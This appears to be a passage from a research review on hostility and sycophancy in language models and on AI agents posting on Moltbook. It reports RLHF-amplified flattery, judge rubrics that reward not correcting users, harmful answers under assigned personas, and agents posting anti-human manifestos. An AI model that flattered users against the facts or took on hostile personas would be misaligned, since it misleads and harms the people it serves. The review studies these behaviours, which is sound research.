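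Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases if flattering replies are overrepresented among the highly rewarded replies that the starting model can already produce. Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the choice of model used to generate training examples can make the trained model more likely to abandon correct answers, even if the examples are neutral.

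Instructions for AI judges can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on scores from judges following such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The team deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the three-point difference shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

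OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, an incident that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite. A model that flatters its users can still write insults for a driver in a car park, because the insults aren't aimed at the user.

### Fewer kinds of reply

Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's replies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 released at successive stages of its training. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants, which kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's variety of meaning.

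The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, but the content did not. An assistant can phrase nearly the same reply in many ways, so counting different words would miss the loss of variety in content. Most of the loss came from training on example answers and on preferences. Versions that skipped both stages and trained only with rewards kept 93% of the variety. For models trained to write out their reasoning, switching the reasoning off did not restore the variety.

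This loss of variety could affect who is targeted even if raters had no preference among targets. Suppose some of a base model's hostile replies to a comment target the commenter, some an absent politician and some a group. A model with less varied replies might target only one of the three, and which one would depend on the training data and the rewards. Karouzos and colleagues tested summaries, stories, code and questions about values, but not insults.

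ChatGPT's sarcastic bystander may be a stock character that a narrowed model falls back on. Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025), in *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, similarly concluded that ChatGPT can reproduce human interaction, but "only stereotypically". The parking study can't show whether this is so, because measuring variety would require many ChatGPT replies to each turn. It would also help to know how varied people's replies might have been, since each dispute records only one human reply.

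### Whether a long quarrel undoes post-training

Hostility can return in a quarrel even if post-training works exactly as intended. Suppose the model in the earlier example joins an argument in which its base version would insult the addressee 80% of the time, insult a group 10% of the time and stay civil 10% of the time. With the same penalties, the assistant insults the addressee in 7.1% of its replies and a group in 4.4%. Insults to the addressee are more than 100 times as common as in the calm conversation and again outnumber insults to groups. The increase comes from the context, which makes the base model far more likely to produce insults.

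The parking results fit this account, but one sufficiently hostile remark, or a request to play a hostile character, could have the same effect as a long context. In *The Assistant Axis*, models instructed to adopt a harmful persona gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without that instruction.

Conversation length by itself seems to have the opposite effect. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be cynical and sarcastic for 100 turns of conversation about entertainment, money and health. On a seven-point scale of inappropriate communication, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini each dropped by about three points, returning most of the way to their polite defaults. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) also reports that models playing characters became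 safer as conversations went on, approaching their usual behaviour.

Long arguments don't always escalate either. For *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), researchers ran 3,110 arguments of 16 turns each between models, starting from derogatory Bangla expressions. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a scale that went up to 5, and fewer than 1% of the arguments ended unresolved. Models assigned the role of aggressor made the first move towards peace 87% of the time, and those assigned the role of victim did so 13% of the time. The models produced slurs that nobody had supplied in 0.68% of the arguments.

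These tests suggest that what the last speaker said and the role the model is playing matter more than the number of turns. None of them combined real human insults with a request to answer as one of the people involved, as the parking study did.

Users seldom create such conditions by abusing an assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from people comparing models. They estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages, counting attempts to force it to break its rules. Those attempts were most common in the first message, while insults and threats built up later. An assistant that tends to return abuse would therefore do so mainly in the later turns of a few conversations, and tests that use single messages would miss it.

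*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in conversations of this kind. A simulated user asked for help with a harmless task, then became frustrated and finally abusive over five turns. Each model went through 48 conversations in English and Chinese. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of them by stating flatly that it would not continue, and GPT-5.6 Sol had ended 15. Claude Fable 5 ended none, but it stopped working on the task in 42 and offered to help later. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

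None of the eight models flatly refused to continue in the first three turns, but they did so in four replies at the fourth turn and in 62 of 384 at the fifth. Their behaviour therefore changed as the abuse grew, but these changes were withdrawals rather than retaliation. Guey and colleagues did not record whether any model insulted the user back, but they published all 2,240 replies, so someone could still count the insults.

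## Agents writing to one another on Moltbook

Moltbook is a site much like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments, vote on them and form communities while people watch. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act without someone typing each request. No researcher assigns the agents' replies, whereas researchers in the parking study specified whom ChatGPT was answering. The site opened on January 27, 2026, and Meta bought it in March. By May it had over 200,000 verified agents, 2 million posts and 15 million comments, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

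Agents on Moltbook can reply to one another in front of a public audience. If speakers attack outsiders to please like-minded readers, agents writing for other agents might attack humans and spare one another. Early impressions fitted this idea, as manifestos against humanity spread across other social media while the agents seemed to quarrel little. This behaviour would reverse the 2021 pattern, in which models leaned towards attacking individuals and away from attacking groups. But the evidence is weak because no study of the site has counted targets directly.

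### How agents take part

Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals. The model works through the checklist by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting on a post or writing one. The site tells agents that "communities need participation to thrive" and to "be the friend who shows up", so even before they read any posts, agents have been instructed to be friendly.

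Comments on Moltbook rarely receive votes, despite the site's size. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments, of which 97.3% had no upvotes, and the whole collection had only 1,084 downvotes. By contrast, 46% of posts received at least one upvote, so any effect of the audience should be stronger in posts than in comments.

### Conflict between agents

The largest study of hostility between agents is *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 148,335 agents, 1,044,201 posts and 3,156,286 comments from Moltbook's first month. The team used a small OpenAI model to label the sentiment and main emotion of posts and comments, and whether they contained conflict. They did the same for a collection of Reddit text.

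Conflict was about as common in Moltbook posts as in Reddit posts, but much less common in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments. Agents also expressed more joy and trust and less anger than people did.

The paper defines conflict as antagonism towards another agent, but the labelling instructions referred to hostile language "directed toward someone else". An insult to a post's author, an absent agent or an agent's owner could all count. The label is therefore closer to a measure of attacks on anyone than of attacks on the addressee.

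The result for posts may also understate hostility considerably, because 57.2% of all posts in the dataset were automated messages for creating units of a digital token. If the team included these messages and none contained an insult, the conflict rate among the remaining posts would be about 2.3 times the overall rate, well above Reddit's.

Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments received no reply, and that most of the replies that did come were neutral. They conclude that agents tend to disengage rather than escalate.

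### When silence is the usual response

Most posts and comments on Moltbook receive no reply, whether hostile or friendly. In the same dataset, 65.6% of posts had no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations went beyond a first reply. To show that agents avoid quarrels, the team would need to find that hostile comments receive fewer replies than friendly ones, but it does not report that comparison.

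Zerhoudi and colleagues found somewhat deeper conversations, partly because they collected 7,243 busy threads a second time to capture the nested replies. But only 14.4% of threads with comments contained a reply to a comment, and 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. For most of the period, the checklist had no step telling agents to look for replies to their posts, so agents may not have read insults they could have returned. The site added one around March 1, but post authors were no more active in their own threads over the next few days, so the missing step may not be the only reason.

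This makes Moltbook almost the opposite of the parking study, where ChatGPT had to reply at every point, so the same model could look vengeful in one setting and restrained in the other.

Conflict spread within threads. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Replies to an early comment were hostile 25.9% of the time if that comment was hostile and 11.1% of the time if it was not.

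Even without a hostile start, replies to comments were hostile about three times as often as comments on posts. If agents become more hostile deeper in a thread, Moltbook's overall rate of hostility may be low partly because so few of its threads go deep. The difference between agents' and Reddit users' comments might therefore be smaller if they were compared at the same depth.

Conflict can spread without retaliation. If a post mocks an absent agent and the commenters join in, both the post and the comments count as conflict, although no one has attacked the agent they are addressing. Some subjects also attract hostility throughout a thread, and one hostile account can leave several comments.

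Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured disagreement, using a classifier trained on debates and social media. It labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflicts and found no argumentative connection in 64.55%. The low conflict rate is weak evidence that the agents were polite, because an insult such as "you're an idiot" may have no argumentative connection to the message it answers.

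### Toxicity without targets

Two studies used the same five labels for harmful content. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers posts from before February 1. Two researchers labelled 381 of these by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labelled the full set. The model agreed with the researchers on 91.86% of the hand-labelled posts. In their April analysis, Zerhoudi and colleagues extended the labels to 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments by giving each text the label of the most similar group of already labelled posts.

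| Label | What it covers | Jiang and colleagues, 44,376 posts | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary discussion | 73.0% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | Scams, leaks, instructions for abuse | 1.4% | 7.2% |

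Neither study recorded who was targeted. "Toxic" covers both an insult to one agent and hatred of a group. Anti-human rhetoric falls under "Manipulative", along with much that isn't hostile, but an insult to humans could also count as "Toxic". The table therefore doesn't show how much hostility was aimed at agents, individual people or humanity.

The fall in safe content from 73% to 39% may reflect the change in labelling method rather than a nastier site. The second method compares the meaning of texts, so it may confuse a post's subject with its tone. Jiang and colleagues labelled 39.74% of political posts safe, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled only 0.22% of political posts and comments safe. A polite post about an election may have received a hostile label because it resembled hostile posts about elections. The same could happen to friendly remarks about humans. But the later study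 also included comments and covered several more weeks, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

On Moltbook, 29.8% of toxic comments were on toxic posts, while only 3.1% of all the labelled text was toxic. If posts with comments were toxic at about that rate, toxic comments appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as chance would predict. This supports the finding that conflict spreads within threads, although the classifier's confusion of subject and tone could also produce such a match. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead treat 29.8% as low, and suggest that commenters bring much of the hostility with them.

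Of the 4,634 toxic posts in the earlier figures, 3,987 appeared between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on January 31. Going by the totals, only about 1.8% of posts outside that hour were toxic. Jiang and colleagues also found that an account called Hackerclaw published 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". They do not say how many of these appeared in the peak hour, but given the numbers, Hackerclaw probably wrote many of the toxic posts in that hour.

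Jiang and colleagues compare the surge to a crowd losing its individual judgement, but one automated account could have produced most of it. Humanity may have been the main target of toxic content in January when measured by number of posts, but most of that hostility may have come from a single source, so counting accounts could give a different answer.

The study's example of a toxic post instead targets another participant on the site. It ridicules KingMolt, an account that had declared itself king and demanded upvotes, for "braindead takes". The post starts a new thread, so it doesn't reply to an earlier message. Because Jiang and colleagues labelled only posts, their figures can't measure attacks on an addressee.

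### Whether Moltbook reverses the Reddit pattern

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts for words expressing attitudes to humans. It classed 646 posts (0.47%) as anti-human, though these were often satirical, and 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human. One anti-human post, a manifesto calling for a "total purge", drew 2,966 comments. Posts like this can shape the site's reputation even if they are rare.

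Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found a similar rate of 0.43% before a shutdown of the site, but keyword counts are rough. The search terms in the paper's first version included "humans are" and "obsolete", which would match "humans are kind" and a complaint about obsolete software, but not "no more humans". Hackerclaw alone published seven times as many posts as Zhang and colleagues classed as anti-human, so their keywords or data must have missed most of its posts.

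Even allowing for these errors, the figures don't show that agents preferred attacking humanity to attacking one another. Conflict in Moltbook comments was low compared with Reddit, but Feng and colleagues still found it in at least 3.6% of comments, several times the share of posts that the keyword searches classed as anti-human. The two rates come from different methods, and some of the 3.6% may be false alarms like those Yue and Vance found when language models judged text containing "you".

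The two kinds of hostility also appeared in different places. Li found that 97.1% of anti-human content was in posts that started threads. The 2021 study compared replies, and hostility to humanity seems to have been rare in Moltbook replies. Comparing posts, which have no addressee, with comments, which do, creates an apparent reversal.

Humanity is also an unusual group to attack. On Reddit, members of a group such as women or religious people may read a comment about them. On Moltbook, the agents are not human, though the people watching are. An anti-human post might please either audience, since people widely shared screenshots of such posts. An owner who wanted human attention therefore had a reason to encourage these posts.

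### Li's case for human prompting

Li argues that people were behind most of the content that made Moltbook famous, including the hostility to humanity. The argument rests on the schedule that agents follow. At first, they checked the site every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

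$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Gaps between posts of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.4. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people. Of all authors, 82% had posted too little to classify.

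Li then traced six themes to the first agent that posted about each. The agents that first posted about consciousness, cryptocurrency and a lobster-themed religion posted at irregular intervals. The first agent to post anti-human content had a CoV of 0.881, which Li classed as mixed, so its timing does not indicate that a person was responsible for the hostility to humanity.

An agent could reach 0.881 without any prompting, because the checklist doesn't require a post at every visit. If an agent checks the site at fixed intervals and posts at random on a share $p$ of its visits, then over many posts

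$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posted on 22% of its visits would have a CoV of about 0.88.

A change of schedule can push the CoV above 1, which random posting of this kind can't do in the long run. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that on February 5 the site changed its check-in interval from every few hours to every 30 minutes. A perfectly regular agent with ten gaps of four hours before the change and 80 gaps of half an hour after it would have a CoV of about 1.2, so Li's method would classify it as influenced by a person. The share of agents in that category rose from 36.8% in Li's first version, with data up to February 5, to 54.8% in the revision, which extended the data to February 10. Li attributes the rise to the longer period and a stricter way of measuring gaps, but the new schedule may have contributed.

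Irregular timing can also come from scripts. When Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents, they found 99 irregular, with typical gaps of under four minutes. They took this as a sign of automation, the opposite of Li's interpretation. Their measurement differs from Li's because they counted comments as well as posts, but irregular timing alone is not enough to identify human involvement.

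After a security breach took Moltbook offline, owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% after the restart, the steepest fall of any theme. Li concludes, mainly from this evidence, that the anti-human content had depended on people's efforts.

A fall in some type of content after the restart is not a reliable sign that humans had prompted it. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and infers that human-operated agents returned first. If so, content that depended on people should have returned early too. But elsewhere in the revised paper, Li states the opposite, that agents running on a schedule resumed before people did. Mentions of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes this to a disruption to the site's suggested topics, not to people being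 absent.

The shutdown itself is also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the first version of Li's paper, on January 31 and February 3, are 68 hours apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around February 2, when the site was supposedly offline.

As further support, Li's first version reported that agents with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on X. Neither relationship was statistically significant with the larger dataset and a simpler analysis of content. Li acknowledges that no posts of known origin were available to check the method.

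The evidence that people were involved in general is better. Li cites an investigation by 404 Media, which found that an unsecured database let people post as any agent. Zhang and colleagues found that activity rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, and concluded that people were probably running most agents interactively. Owners switching off their computers at night could also produce this pattern. People may well have prompted many of the anti-human posts, but Li's timing data do not show that they prompted most of them.

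### Personas, instructions and models

Owners can influence an agent's posts without prompting each one, because they write a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an owner can use this file to make an agent spread spam or manipulate others, so a harmful post may not reflect the agent's own intent. An agent instructed in this file to despise humans could post on a perfectly regular schedule, and Li's method would classify it as autonomous.

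Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of these files by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. They measured how often phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" appeared per sentence. The first five agents in the table used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with different personalities, and the other four used different models.

| Agent | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|
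| Default personality | 10.8 |
| Contrarian | 32.7 |
| Explainer | 10.6 |
| Mirror, a cooperative personality | 7.7 |
| Oracle, which spoke rarely | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 13.6 |

Changing the personality had a larger effect than changing the model. The contrarian agent disagreed three times as often as the default agent, although both used the same model and training data. The experiment shows how much a persona can change the tone of replies, but it does not show whether a persona changes whom they attack, because the word "however" is not an insult and each condition had only one agent.

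These influences prevent a clean comparison with training data. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profiles, and of those, 89% named Claude. For most accounts, researchers therefore don't know which model wrote the text, what data it was trained on or how post-training changed it. The Reddit text that Feng and colleagues used is a human baseline, not the Moltbook agents' training data.

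An experiment like Wilson and colleagues' could avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know each agent's model, persona and instructions. It would need many agents in each condition, and annotators to record whether each hostile comment targeted the author of the preceding message, another agent, an individual person or humanity.
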